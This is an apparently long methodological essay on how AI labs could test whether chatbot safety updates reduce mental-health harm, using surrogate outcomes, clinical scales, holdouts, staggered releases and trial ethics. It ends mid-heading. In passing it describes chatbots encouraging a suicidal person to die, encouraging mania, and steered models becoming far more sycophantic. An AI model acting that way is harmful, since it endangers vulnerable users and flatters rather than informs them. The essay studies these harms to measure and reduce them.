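The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group distinguishes validated surrogates from "reasonably likely" and merely "candidate" ones. On current evidence, a compliance rate is a candidate. The group accepts that a surrogate may qualify without extensive clinical evidence if it lies directly in the path of the disease or is the disease itself. Doctors treat hepatitis C as cured, for instance, if the virus is still undetectable 12 weeks after treatment. A reply that encourages a suicidal person to die seems similarly close to the harm, which is a good reason to remove such replies without waiting for a trial. But the percentage of such replies doesn't measure how often people are injured, and most labs' standards also cover much milder lapses.

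A lab with many users could find out whether it deserves more. It would take a series of updates, perhaps a dozen, and for each one randomly decide which users receive it first. In each comparison it would measure the difference in the share of substandard replies (Δ*S*) and, over the following months, the difference in the share of users who come to harm (Δ*H*). It would then fit a line through the dozen results:

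Δ*H* = *α* + *β*Δ*S*

Here *β* is the change in harm that goes with each percentage-point change in the share of bad replies, and *α* is the change in harm when that share stays the same. The compliance rate would be a good surrogate if *β* were clearly above zero, *α* were close to zero, and the results lay near the line.

Suppose *β* is 0.05 and an update cuts bad replies from 4% to 2%. If *α* is zero, the share of users who come to harm falls by 0.1 percentage points. If *α* is 0.2 percentage points because new models tend to keep people talking for longer, the share rises by 0.1 points even though the replies have improved. The line would be too uncertain to use unless the updates in the series differed a lot in how much they improved compliance. The lab would also have to measure harm in users, since another score based on the chatbot's text would only test one surrogate against another.

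DeMets and colleagues warn that a surrogate that works for one class of drugs may fail for another, and that findings in adults may not apply to children. Similarly, a lab that rewrote its standard, gave its chatbot a long-term memory or opened it to teenagers would have to check again whether its surrogate predicts the real outcome. Manyara and colleagues advise researchers who use a surrogate to consider collecting the real outcome as well, since the data can help validate the surrogate later and may reveal harms.

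### Endpoints for each harm

The table lists outcomes a lab could measure in users. The smallest important change is the smallest difference in score that a person would notice and care about. The figures for the PHQ-9 and the WHO-5 are common conventions, but the true values vary between groups.

| Endpoint | What it measures | Scoring | Smallest important change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 | Nine symptoms of depression in the past two weeks | 0 to 27, higher is worse | About 5 points |
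| WHO-5 | Good mood, calm, energy, rest and interest in the past two weeks | 0 to 100, higher is better | About 10 points |
| UCLA Loneliness Scale | How often a person feels alone, left out or without companionship | 20 to 80 in the full version, higher is lonelier | No agreed figure |
| Columbia scale | The severity of suicidal thoughts, and any suicidal behaviour | Levels of severity for thoughts, a record of events for behaviour | Not a matter of points: any attempt counts |
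| Scales of dependence on AI | Craving, distress without the chatbot, loss of control | Differs between scales | No agreed figure |
| Time with other people | Hours or contacts, from diaries or questionnaires | Differs between methods | No agreed figure |
| Emergency care and hospital admission | Visits and stays for psychiatric reasons, from medical records | A count | Every event counts |
| Death | Deaths from suicide or from any cause, from official records | A count | Every event counts |

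The PHQ-9 is short and widely used, so its results are easy to compare. However, it asks about sleep, appetite and tiredness, which physical illness can also affect. Its only question about suicide combines thoughts of being better off dead with thoughts of self-harm, so a positive answer is hard to interpret without a follow-up interview.

The WHO-5 covers only positive feelings, so it can detect a loss of well-being in people who aren't ill, but it gives little information about why they feel worse. It could also mislead a lab about mania, because a user who is becoming manic may report feeling cheerful, energetic and full of interest. If a chatbot encouraged the mania, the user's WHO-5 score could rise, and their PHQ-9 score might improve too. Neither questionnaire covers delusions, and people with delusions often don't recognize them as false. To support a claim about psychosis or mania,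 a lab therefore needs a clinician to interview users, or at least a record of new and worsening episodes.

Loneliness scales measure how lonely a person feels, and a chatbot can relieve that feeling while its user sees fewer people. Time with other people is therefore a useful second outcome to measure. Kirk and colleagues, for example, used an eight-question version of the UCLA Loneliness Scale alongside the Lubben-6, which asks how many relatives and friends a person is in touch with and can turn to. Contact is an imperfect measure too, because people remember it poorly, it changes slowly, and more of it is not always better, for instance for someone with an abusive family.

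The Columbia scale separates a wish to be dead from an intention to act, and thoughts from behaviour. It is the most relevant questionnaire for claims about suicide, but it relies on honest answers, and someone who has confided only in a chatbot may not tell a researcher about suicidal thoughts. Researchers also have to help any participant they learn is in danger. Doing so in both groups of a trial may prevent some of the harm that would have revealed a difference between the two chatbots.

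Scales of dependence on AI are the least developed. A person who uses a chatbot for hours to run a business could score highly on questions about frequency without having a problem. Questions about neglected work, failed attempts to cut down and distress when the service is unavailable measure the harm more directly. Kirk and colleagues asked participants how sad they felt when conversations ended. They also let participants spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot at the end of the study, and 44% chose to. Observing this choice avoids some of the bias in questionnaires, but the researchers acknowledge that people are often polite to machines.

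Medical records don't depend on what participants choose to tell researchers, and an emergency visit matters more than a few points on a questionnaire. But the number of visits also depends on whether people can reach and afford care, and an improved chatbot could increase visits by persuading people in danger to go to hospital. A lab would therefore need to know why people came and how ill they were. A rise in visits alongside a fall in suicide attempts would be good news. Deaths are the clearest outcome, but officials can take months to decide whether a death was a suicide, and deaths are too rare for most studies to compare.

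No single outcome covers all the harms, so the outcomes measured should match the harm a lab claims to have mitigated. For suicide and self-harm, the best evidence would combine suicidal behaviour, measured on the Columbia scale, with emergency care and hospital admissions. A claim about emotional reliance needs a measure of dependence that covers daily functioning, along with a measure of time spent with other people. Outside experts who advised the US Food and Drug Administration on AI therapy devices saw a need for new measures as well as existing ones, according to the agency's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025).

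### Averages and deteriorations

Reporting only the average can hide harm, even on a well-chosen scale. For example, two groups of 1,000 people might start with the same PHQ-9 scores. With the old chatbot, 980 people stay the same and 20 get worse by 8 points, so the average rises by 0.16. With the new one, 950 people improve by 1.5 points and 50 get worse by 8, so the average falls by about 1.03. The new chatbot looks better by 1.2 points, but more than twice as many people got much worse. The 950 improvements are also too small for most people to notice.

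The problem is greater for a product with a huge general audience, because the people at risk are a small share of it. OpenAI saw explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in 0.15% of its users. Suppose a chatbot worsened the depression scores of that share of its users by 10 points on the PHQ-9. Among a million users, 1,500 people would have much worse depression, but the average score would rise by only 0.015 points. No trial of a realistic size could detect that rise, and anyone who saw it would dismiss it as trivial.

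Researchers can avoid this by also counting deteriorations, the people whose scores worsen by more than a set amount. Scores vary a little from one day to the next even if nothing has changed, so many trials use a threshold called reliable change:

1.96 × *SD* × √(2(1 − *r*))

where *SD* is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores are spread, and *r* is the scale's reliability, from 0 to 1. With a standard deviation of 5 points and a reliability of 0.8, the threshold is 6.2. A person's PHQ-9 score would have to rise by at least 7 points to count, although a rise of 5 might already matter to that person.

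The threshold for counting someone as worse can affect the result. *Effects of a Self-Guided Transdiagnostic Smartphone App on Patient Empowerment* compared how many people's PHQ-9 depression scores had worsened after eight weeks with and without an app. Fewer people worsened with the app, but the evidence was strong when a rise of any size counted (p < 0.001) and borderline when only rises large enough to matter did (p = 0.05). A lab should therefore state its threshold before it sees the data.

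Counts of deterioration also need a comparison group, because some people get worse whatever they receive. Roughly 3% to 10% of psychotherapy patients deteriorate, according to *Bridging the gap from medical to psychological safety assessment*. In a trial of online gratitude exercises, *Effectiveness of a guided multicomponent internet and mobile gratitude training program*, depression reliably improved in 46 of the 100 people given the exercises and reliably worsened in 13. It worsened in 22 of the 98 people on the waiting list, so the exercises may have prevented some deteriorations, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Without the waiting list, readers might have blamed the exercises for the 13 deteriorations.

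In their chatbot trial, Kirk and colleagues found no overall effect of a friendlier chatbot on emotional or social health, but 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which the researchers regard as a possible sign of dependence. They sorted every participant into one of four categories, so the 23% probably includes people whose feelings barely changed. The difference between the randomized groups is better evidence. About one extra person showed this pattern for every 23 who used a friendlier version instead of a colder one.

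### How well trials record adverse events

Questionnaires detect only the harms they cover. In *USleep*, a trial of audio recordings for better sleep, researchers also asked participants to describe any lasting negative effects. One participant reported coming to rely on the app to fall asleep when it wasn't necessary. A sleep quality score would not have shown this reliance, and might have improved.

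Researchers are supposed to record adverse events, meaning any harmful events during a study, whether or not the product caused them. An adverse event is serious if, for example, it leads to death, disability or a hospital stay. Researchers include events with other apparent causes because they often can't tell the cause from a single case. If the study's groups are large enough, comparing them can show whether the product made such events more common.

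*Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* counted any physical or mental health event that participants reported, whether or not it was related to the app. About 37% of the 322 people in the AI group reported one, compared with 38% of the 209 in the control group. Without the control group, the 37% would sound alarming. Such a broad count, which included injuries, infections and stress at work, could still easily hide a small increase in severe psychiatric events. Trials of chatbots should therefore report those events separately.

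Many trials of digital mental health products don't report adverse events. Munir, Dallison and colleagues reviewed 37 studies of self-guided programs for young people in *How have contemporary studies evaluating self-help digital mental health interventions* (September 2026). Just over half of the studies were randomized trials. Only 12 studies (32%) described how the researchers looked for adverse events, and only eight (22%) reported them as an outcome. One study that did neither tested brief online programs, including one meant to reduce self-harm, on more than 6,000 teenagers. Another tested an AI chatbot on students with depression. The reviewers searched two main databases and may have missed some studies, but other reviews have found similar gaps. In *Identifying and Categorizing Adverse Events in Trials of Digital Mental Health Interventions*, six of 23 trials reported adverse events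 in their main results.

Reporting can also be misleading. *Effectiveness of lay workers delivering behavioural activation for people with depression* describes a trial in which 47 participants (15%) had higher suicide scores than at the start. Clinicians found none of them in immediate danger, and the trial reported no adverse events. *Adverse Events of Mood Monitoring and Ambulatory Assessment* found that 15 of 77 studies reported adverse events, but they did so by counting dropouts, which misses anyone who was harmed and stayed. Reports also often lack a judgement of whether the product caused an event. *Adverse Events Reporting in Digital Interventions Evaluations for Psychosis* collected 593 reports from trials of digital products for psychosis. The trial teams had linked 29 events to the product or the study procedures, but 27% of the studies lacked this information for at least some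 events.

*Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies of chatbots built for mental health. None of the studies defined an adverse event, and only two reported a formal process for monitoring adverse events. In one of these, a trial of the chatbot Therabot, the adverse events included inappropriate medical advice, and staff had to step in 13 times. That is a count of bad replies rather than of people who got worse. Five of the 21 studies excluded people with suicidal thoughts, and the Therabot trial also excluded people with severe depression, mania or psychosis. A finding of no serious harm in such a study is therefore weak evidence about the users labs most need to protect.

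Automatic safety alerts are not enough to show that a chatbot is doing less harm. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, 8% of participants set off at least one alert, but a clinician reviewed every alert and found none that met the threshold for a phone call. Alerts also miss anyone who gets worse without writing about it.

Research on digital mental health offers better methods. In a 2026 trial of online stress management, *Self-Guided Internet-Based Mindfulness-Informed Stress Management for Generalized Anxiety Disorder*, researchers asked participants about negative experiences at every scheduled assessment, and a psychiatrist judged how severe each event was and whether the program had probably caused it. *Identifying, Monitoring, and Reporting Adverse Events in Digital Mental Health* (Gomez Bergin, Valentine and colleagues, 2026) proposes guidelines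 called AVERT as a minimum standard for UK trials. A lab could apply the same approach to a sample of its users, asking everyone the same questions on the same schedule whichever version of the chatbot they had. Ideally, the clinicians judging the events would be independent of the lab and wouldn't know which version each person had used.

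## Randomized assignment, chosen use and staged releases

A lab that measured outcomes in its users would probably find that the heaviest users were doing worst. In a survey of 20,847 people, those who used AI more often had somewhat more symptoms of depression, anxiety and irritability. *Generative artificial intelligence (AI) use and depressive symptoms*, a commentary on that survey, objects that answers collected at one time cannot establish whether the AI use or the symptoms came first. Lonely or depressed people may turn to chatbots more, and a third factor, such as a divorce, could cause both the symptoms and the heavier use.

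When people choose how much to use a product (self-selection), there can be a large gap between heavy and light users even if the product has no effect. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users. 200 are lonely from the start and score 50 on the UCLA Loneliness Scale, and the other 800 score 35. The chatbot changes nobody's score, but 60% of the lonely people become heavy users, compared with 15% of the others.

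| | Lonely from the start | Others | Average loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who choose heavy use | 120 | 120 | 42.5 |
| People who choose light use | 80 | 680 | 36.6 |
| People assigned at random to heavy use | 100 | 400 | 38 |
| People assigned at random to light use | 100 | 400 | 38 |

When people choose, the heavy users score 5.9 points higher, which looks like harm. When researchers assign half the users to heavy use at random, both halves contain the same share of lonely people and the gap disappears. In general,

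observed gap = effect of heavy use + gap that would exist anyway

Random assignment brings the last term close to zero if the groups are large, even for causes that nobody measured. Statistical adjustment is weaker because it can miss causes that arise after the study begins. Even if researchers compare heavy and light users who were equally lonely at the start, someone whose relationship ends in the second week may become lonelier and use the chatbot more, and the starting score won't reflect the breakup.

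Surveying the same people repeatedly helps show whether loneliness or chatbot use came first. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, people who felt emotionally isolated went on to use chatbots more for company, and people who used them more felt more isolated four months later. On a broader measure of social connection, less connected people later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not predict a significant loss of connection. The study makes it less likely that loneliness driving use is the whole explanation. However, participants chose how much to use a chatbot, so a third factor could have raised both loneliness and use. *Living with AI Companions*, which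 surveyed Character.AI users about a year apart, has the same limitation.

A lab that ignores self-selection can make two mistakes. It might limit heavy use that is mainly a symptom of loneliness, which would take away a comfort without making anyone less lonely. It might also credit an update with reducing loneliness when the update actually drove the loneliest users to a competitor, leaving a less lonely group behind.

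### The MIT and OpenAI trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for 28 days. The researchers, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined three ways of using ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with three types of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). A personal conversation might be about what the participant was most grateful for, and a non-personal one about whether remote work makes companies more productive. The researchers measured loneliness, social interaction with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

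Every participant had a chatbot, and the researchers did not randomize how much people used it. On average, participants spent just over five minutes a day with it.

The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported that voice chatbots seemed at first to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but these advantages shrank among heavy users, especially with the neutral voice. Personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness and less dependence than open-ended ones. Non-personal conversations were associated with more dependence among heavy users. Across all conditions, people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable.

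Fang and colleagues revised the paper in October 2025, and the new, much simpler abstract reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions. The study's clearest result is that people who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, regardless of their condition, but the researchers did not randomize how much people used it.

Several of the first version's findings compared heavy users in one condition with heavy users in another, which undoes some of the benefit of randomization. Random assignment makes whole groups alike at the start, but it doesn't make their heavy users alike. For example, many kinds of people might talk for a long time to an engaging voice, while only unusually lonely people might do so with a neutral one. Heavy users of the neutral voice would then be lonelier than heavy users of the engaging voice, even if neither voice affected loneliness.

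Fortune (2025) opened its report on the first version by suggesting that ChatGPT "might be making its most loyal users lonelier". Three days earlier, the two institutions' joint post, *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2025), had described the links with extended use as "correlations, while not causal". But the post also stated, less carefully, that non-personal conversations "tended to increase emotional dependence", especially with heavy use, which most readers would take as a causal claim.

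The first version also reported that participants were less lonely on average after the four weeks. The study had no comparison group without a chatbot, so nobody can tell whether ChatGPT was responsible. People may sign up for a study at a lonely time and feel better a month later anyway.

Two smaller trials did include such a group. One is Guingrich and Graziano's *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), in which an AI companion had no overall effect compared with word games. The other, described in UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), followed 296 first-semester university students for two weeks. Students who texted another student every day became less lonely, while those who chatted with a supportive AI friend did no better than those who wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Ben Tappin argues in *Are AI Chatbots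 Harmful or Beneficial?* that the measured effect of a chatbot depends on what people would have done without it.

The lack of significant effects in the MIT and OpenAI trial does not prove that the conditions were equally safe. About 327 people used each mode (text, neutral voice or engaging voice). A simple comparison of two modes would have a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.15 standard deviations, or narrower if the researchers adjusted for starting scores. The trial could therefore detect a moderate average effect, but it could easily have missed a small one, or a severe effect on a few people.

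The trial therefore supports only the claim that, over four weeks of light use, an engaging voice did not noticeably increase average loneliness or dependence among US adults compared with text. It does not show that ChatGPT leaves people no lonelier than they would be without a chatbot, because every participant had one. It also does not show that a time limit would protect heavy users. To test that, OpenAI would have to randomize the amount of use, preferably by asking a random half of willing heavy users to cut down, since asking people to use a chatbot more could harm them.

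### The Oxford and UK AI Security Institute trials

Kirk and colleagues, mainly at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that studies AI risks), randomized how warm the chatbot was. Warmth is closer to what labs change when they try to reduce emotional dependence.

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them step by step before it produces a reply. The researchers trained a steering vector, another list of numbers that shifts the model's replies towards friendliness, and added it to the activations partway through the process:

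*h*′ = *h* + *λv*

Here *h* is the original activations, *v* is the steering vector and *λ* is the strength of the change. The team used Meta's open model Llama 3.1 70B, with *λ* set to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. At 1, the warmest setting, the model's replies included jokes, simulated emotions and expressions of interest in building a relationship. At −1 they were cold and formal. In a preliminary study, 297 people confirmed that the model seemed friendlier as *λ* rose and remained about equally coherent.

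The team steered the model rather than just instructing it to be warm or cold, because users can override instructions. A trial participant who talks a cold chatbot into being warm has in effect chosen their own group. When the researchers simulated users who asked the model to change its manner, instructed models shifted by 3.9 to 4.5 points on a ten-point scale of friendliness, while strongly steered ones shifted by less than 0.25.

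However, steering changed the model's sycophancy as well as its warmth. In a separate test, its sycophancy score rose from 37% to 89% as the researchers raised *λ* from −1.5 to 1.5. The trials therefore can't separate the effect of a warm manner from the effect of agreeing with the user. A lab that made its chatbot less flattering but equally warm, or less warm but equally flattering, might get a different result.

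The two trials had 3,534 UK adults in total. In the daily group, 2,028 people signed up to talk to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the single-exposure group, 1,506 people talked to it once and answered more questions about a month later. The researchers also randomly assigned people in both groups to talk about either emotional and personal topics or British policy debates, and to use a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations.

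In the first daily conversation, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, this lead had fallen to four points, as people tired of the warm versions and grew to like the cold ones. A lab that chose between versions based on users' first impressions would therefore overestimate how much they would like the warm one after a month.

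By contrast, attachment was stronger with the warm versions. Participants' weekly ratings of their sadness when conversations ended, which the researchers call separation distress, were six points higher on average. The ratings also rose by about two points a week across all the groups, and slightly faster with warmer versions. Most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose access, so some of it may reflect sadness about the end of the study. That would not explain the difference between the warm and cold versions, since the study ended for everyone.

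Warmth had no discernible effect on emotional or social health after four weeks. The difference in emotional health, a combined score for depression, anxiety and well-being, was 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). The difference in social health, which covers loneliness and social contact, was 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals are narrow, since 0.05 standard deviations is a quarter of a point on a questionnaire with a standard deviation of 5 points. The warm versions improved people's mood immediately after a conversation, but the benefit faded over the month. A lab that measured only mood after each chat could have mistaken this temporary lift for an improvement in mental health.

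People who discussed emotional topics every day ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations (0.01 to 0.11). To find out whether the emotional conversations did harm or the political ones did good, the researchers compared both groups with people who had talked to the chatbot only once. Those who discussed emotions daily were doing about as well as the single-use group, while those who discussed politics were doing better, which suggests that the political conversations helped and the emotional ones had little effect. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to daily or single use, so the daily and single-use groups may have differed from the start. The same caution applies to the finding that people were twice as likely to choose to say goodbye to the chatbot after a month as after one conversation.

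The trials are good evidence that a warm, agreeable manner causes attachment. A lab could cite them to explain why it made its chatbot less warm. Whether a particular change would help depends on the starting point, because attachment peaked at *λ* = 0.5. The researchers also graded 100 models on the same scale, and the median model released in 2025 was about as warm as Llama at *λ* = 0.28. A typical lab would therefore have to make its chatbot noticeably colder, and a small increase in warmth could bring it closer to the peak.

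Dependence may also be a greater problem with emotional conversations. For every 11 people who discussed emotional topics with a warm version instead of politics with a cold one, about one more came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. For warmth alone, it was one more in every 23.

The trials do not support claims about suicide or psychosis. The participants came from the general public, so few would have been in crisis, and they used the chatbot for minutes a day. A lab would also have to repeat the experiment with its own chatbot, comparing versions from before and after it added a safeguard.

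*People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being* (2025) comes closer to such a comparison. Participants talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships. Among other things, the researchers randomized whether the model had minimal or safety-oriented instructions, and they measured participants' mood and well-being. A lab could test a real safeguard the same way, with more people and for longer.

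### Holdouts

Labs have an advantage over university researchers because they can randomize changes to a product that people already use. The most direct way to do this is to use a holdout, a randomly chosen group of users who do not receive a change for a set time. For example, a lab could leave 5% of users on the old version for eight weeks, update everyone else, and ask random samples of both groups the same questions about their mental health.

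The lab should include everyone it assigned to each group in the comparison, even people who stopped using the chatbot. If an update drives away the most dependent users and the lab surveys only those who stay, it brings back the self-selection that the holdout was meant to remove.

A lab should also look separately at the users most at risk. OpenAI analysed nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions and found that emotional engagement was rare, and that even among heavy users of voice mode, only a small group engaged emotionally in much of their use. The company warned that platform-wide averages could hide effects on such a small group. A lab should identify these users from their behaviour before the update, because the update may change who appears to be at risk.

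A holdout relies on the assumption that each user's outcome depends only on the version that user has. The assumption fails if people share accounts, or if a teenager in the updated group borrows a friend's older version. Such mixing usually makes an effect look smaller. If a fifth of the holdout gets the update anyway, a lab will measure only 80% of the true difference.

Experiments on individuals can miss effects that spread between people. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that randomized trials are neither necessary nor sufficient to establish causes. It criticises using experiments run with Meta to rule out moderate or larger effects of the company's platforms on polarization and extremism. Someone who leaves a social network for a few weeks still lives among people who use it, so the experiment can miss how the network changes a whole society.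 This is less of a problem for chatbots, because conversations with them are mostly private. But if chatbots changed how students across a school support each other, students in the holdout group would be affected too, and comparing the groups would miss the effect.

### Staggered releases

A lab that does not want to hold back individual users can release an update in one region before another. It then compares how much outcomes change in each place, a method that researchers call difference-in-differences:

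effect = (*A*₂ − *A*₁) − (*B*₂ − *B*₁)

*A* is the rate of harm in the region that gets the update first, *B* is the rate in the region that waits, and the numbers mark the periods before and after the first release. Suppose psychiatric emergencies fall from 20 to 15 per 10,000 users in region A and from 18 to 16 in region B. Because the rate also fell by two in region B, which didn't have the update, a better estimate is that the update prevented three emergencies per 10,000 users, rather than the five suggested by comparing region A before and after the release.

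Comparing a region that has received an update with one that hasn't works only if rates of harm in the two regions would have changed by the same amount without the update. Canada and Australia would be a poor pair, for example, because one enters winter as the other enters summer, and the seasons can affect people's moods. School exams, a widely reported suicide or the closure of a crisis service could also affect one region and not the other. A lab can check whether the two rates moved together in earlier months. If they did, the comparison is more credible, though an event in the month of the release could still have affected only one region.

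If a lab releases an update in one region before another, it cannot tell the update's effect from that of a local event, even with millions of users, because such an event can affect everyone in a region at once. The lab would do better to divide its market into dozens of regions and randomize the order in which they get the update.

A release by date can be the weakest of these designs or one of the strongest. If everyone gets the update on the same day, the lab can only compare results with the past and has to assume that nothing else changed. OpenAI's traffic figures from October 2025 have this weakness. If the lab instead randomly chooses which users get the update each week over several weeks, those still waiting act as a shrinking holdout. But once everyone has the update, the lab can no longer compare updated users with people who never had it, so it may miss harms that take months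 to develop.

### Randomized encouragement

Some safeguards, such as parental controls, work only if people turn them on. Comparing families that use them with families that don't would be misleading, because parents who turn them on probably supervise their children more closely in other ways. In a randomized encouragement design, everyone can use the safeguard, but the lab invites only a random half of users to turn it on. The lab then compares everyone it invited with everyone it didn't, whether or not they used the safeguard.

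To estimate the effect of the safeguard itself, the lab divides the difference in harm by the difference in use:

effect = (*H*₁ − *H*₀) / (*U*₁ − *U*₀)

*H* is the share of people who come to harm, *U* is the share who use the safeguard, and 1 and 0 mark the invited and uninvited groups. Suppose 30% of invited users turn the safeguard on, compared with 10% of uninvited users, and 1.8% of invited users get much worse, compared with 2.0% of uninvited users. The invitation then reduces harm by 0.2 percentage points. Since it leads a fifth of invited users to turn on a safeguard they otherwise wouldn't have used, the estimated effect on that fifth is five times as large, or one percentage point.

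This calculation assumes that the invitation affects harm only by getting people to use the safeguard, and that it doesn't put anyone off using it. The invitation might break the first assumption by prompting parents to talk to their children. If those conversations alone accounted for half of the 0.2-point reduction, the true effect of the safeguard would be half a point. The estimate also applies only to people whom the invitation persuades to use the safeguard, and they may not include those in the greatest danger.

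*Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt*, a trial protocol, describes the use of this approach with people at risk of suicide. Researchers used health records to identify outpatients at increased risk and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group continued with usual care. The second was also offered a care manager, who would contact them regularly to assess their risk and help them get follow-up care. The third was also offered online training in skills from dialectical behaviour therapy, which teaches people to cope with intense emotions. The researchers planned to count suicide attempts using medical, insurance and death records, so they did not depend on patients answering a survey. A lab rarely has access to such records, but it could ask volunteers for permission to link theirs.

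### The ethics of withholding a safeguard

A holdout trial would require a lab that believes its update prevents suicides to leave randomly chosen people with a more dangerous chatbot. Most of them would never have agreed to take part in an experiment, and some would be children or people too unwell to give meaningful consent. If someone in the holdout died, the lab would have to explain to the family that a safer version existed and that a random draw had decided who got it. The lab would also have a financial interest in the result. The objection is weaker for encouragement designs, because anyone can use the safeguard, but the lab still decides not to tell some people about something that might help them.

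One reply is that the lab doesn't know whether the safeguard helps, and researchers generally consider a randomized trial acceptable when they don't know which option is better. Better chatbot responses don't show that the safeguard helps, just as fewer extra heartbeats didn't show that heart drugs saved lives. The suicide prevention trial, which Simon and colleagues published in *JAMA* in 2022, is an even closer example. Among nearly 19,000 outpatients, those offered online skills training had about a 29% higher risk of self-harm than those who received only their usual care. The program used techniques from an established therapy, and most people would have expected it to be harmless at worst.

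A lab can justify keeping an update from a holdout group only while it doesn't know whether the update leaves users better off. Until it knows, it should claim only that the chatbot's replies have improved, not that the update has mitigated the harm.

Some safeguards are also more certain to help than others. A lab doesn't need a trial to know that its chatbot shouldn't encourage a suicidal person to die, and it should fix that for everyone at once. It is much less clear whether people benefit from break reminders, a colder manner or automatic crisis-line referrals, which some people in crisis have found distressing. A lab could fix the obvious dangers for everyone and randomize only the changes whose effects are in doubt, but it would then have no randomized evidence about the most clearly necessary safeguards.

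Another reply is that the delay can be short. Labs often release updates gradually for technical reasons, and in that case choosing the order at random doesn't deny anyone a safeguard they could otherwise have had. When a lab could update everyone immediately, the delay can harm the users who wait. In the earlier hypothetical, a lab has 100,000 users in distress, and an update cuts serious harm from 200 people a week to 120. A holdout of 5% for two weeks would mean about eight more people harmed. If the update instead increased harm by the same amount, a lab with no holdout would harm 80 more people every week until somebody noticed. But a holdout this small and short would have only about an even chance of detecting the improvement. A longer or larger holdout would be more informative but would expose more people to the worse version, whichever that is.

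Stopping rules limit how long users stay on the less safe version. Before the trial begins, the lab specifies when an independent board will look at the results and how large a difference would end the trial. If users with the update are clearly doing better, the holdout gets it early, and if they are doing worse, the lab withdraws it. The board has to set a stricter threshold than usual because each look is another chance to mistake random variation for a real difference. If it looked five times and used the ordinary 5% threshold every time, it would have about a 14% chance of stopping a trial in which the two versions were equally safe. Stopping rules also need data that arrive quickly, so emergency visits are more suitable than official records of suicide.

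Ethics committees approved the trial by MIT and OpenAI and the trials by Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. Kirk and colleagues also obtained participants' informed consent and gave them educational material every week and a full explanation at the end. Participants had a button to report harm and end a conversation, but they used it only for technical problems. A lab could adopt the same protections and, to address its financial interest, let outsiders decide whether the trial should go ahead, continue or stop.

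Researchers sometimes withhold help even from people known to be at risk. *Pragmatic randomised controlled trial of two brief community practice-based interventions for self-harm* (Lockwood, Goodwin and colleagues, 2025) compared two six-week therapies with no treatment. A lab could similarly invite users to join a trial, explain that some will get an update later than others, and keep emergency protections on for everyone. The volunteers might differ from other users, so the results might not apply to all users, but the comparison between the two groups of volunteers would still be fair.

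The suicide prevention trial handled consent differently. The researchers assigned patients to groups before contacting them, and did not contact those who stayed in usual care. Leaving people uncontacted is easier to defend when they lose nothing they would have had without the trial. A lab could make the same argument while an update is experimental, but not once it has decided the update should be standard for everyone else.

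## What to compare against, and the digital placebo

Even in a randomized trial, the result depends on the comparator, which is what the other group receives. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, 2026) describes a three-week trial with 147 adults. Some used ChatMind, a chatbot built to deliver therapy, some talked to ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, and the rest only filled in questionnaires. Compared with questionnaires alone, depression scores on the PHQ-9 improved by 2.7 points more with ChatMind and 2.5 points more with ChatGPT. The two chatbots differed by only 0.2 points (the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.6 points in ChatMind's favour to 2.2 in ChatGPT's).

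ChatMind's maker could truthfully say that its product reduces depression, even though nobody has shown it to be better than ChatGPT. Participants also knew which group they were in, so their expectations of a chatbot may account for part of both improvements.

### One update, six comparators

Suppose people in distress start using a lab's updated chatbot, which has a new safeguard. Over eight weeks, their average PHQ-9 score improves from 16 to 12. The table compares this improvement with results from six other groups. All the numbers are invented.

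| What the other group receives | Their improvement | Apparent benefit of the updated chatbot | Reading of "mitigated" that the comparison bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 2 | Acceptability |
| A place on a waiting list | 1 | 3 | Acceptability, but weakly |
| Another activity, such as a diary | 3 | 1 | Acceptability |
| The updated chatbot with a sham safeguard | 3.5 | 0.5 | Outcome, for the safeguard alone |
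| The previous model | 4.5 | −0.5 | Response, exposure and outcome |
| Conversations with a person | 5 | −1 | Acceptability, by a demanding standard |

Distressed users improved by four points with the updated model but would have improved by 4.5 with the old one, so the update made things slightly worse. The lab could still truthfully announce the four-point improvement, or say that these users did better than people without a chatbot. The real safeguard is worth half a point compared with a sham safeguard, but people with the sham did a full point worse than people with the old model, so some other part of the update is doing harm.

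The previous model is the natural comparator for a claim that harm has fallen. People without a chatbot receive no replies, so comparing against them can't show whether bad replies have become rarer or reach fewer users. They can help a lab judge whether the remaining harm is acceptable, because they show how much harm distressed people would come to anyway. The previous model is a poor guide to acceptability because, if it was dangerous, its successor could be much safer and still leave people worse off than having no chatbot.

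### What the digital placebo effect contains

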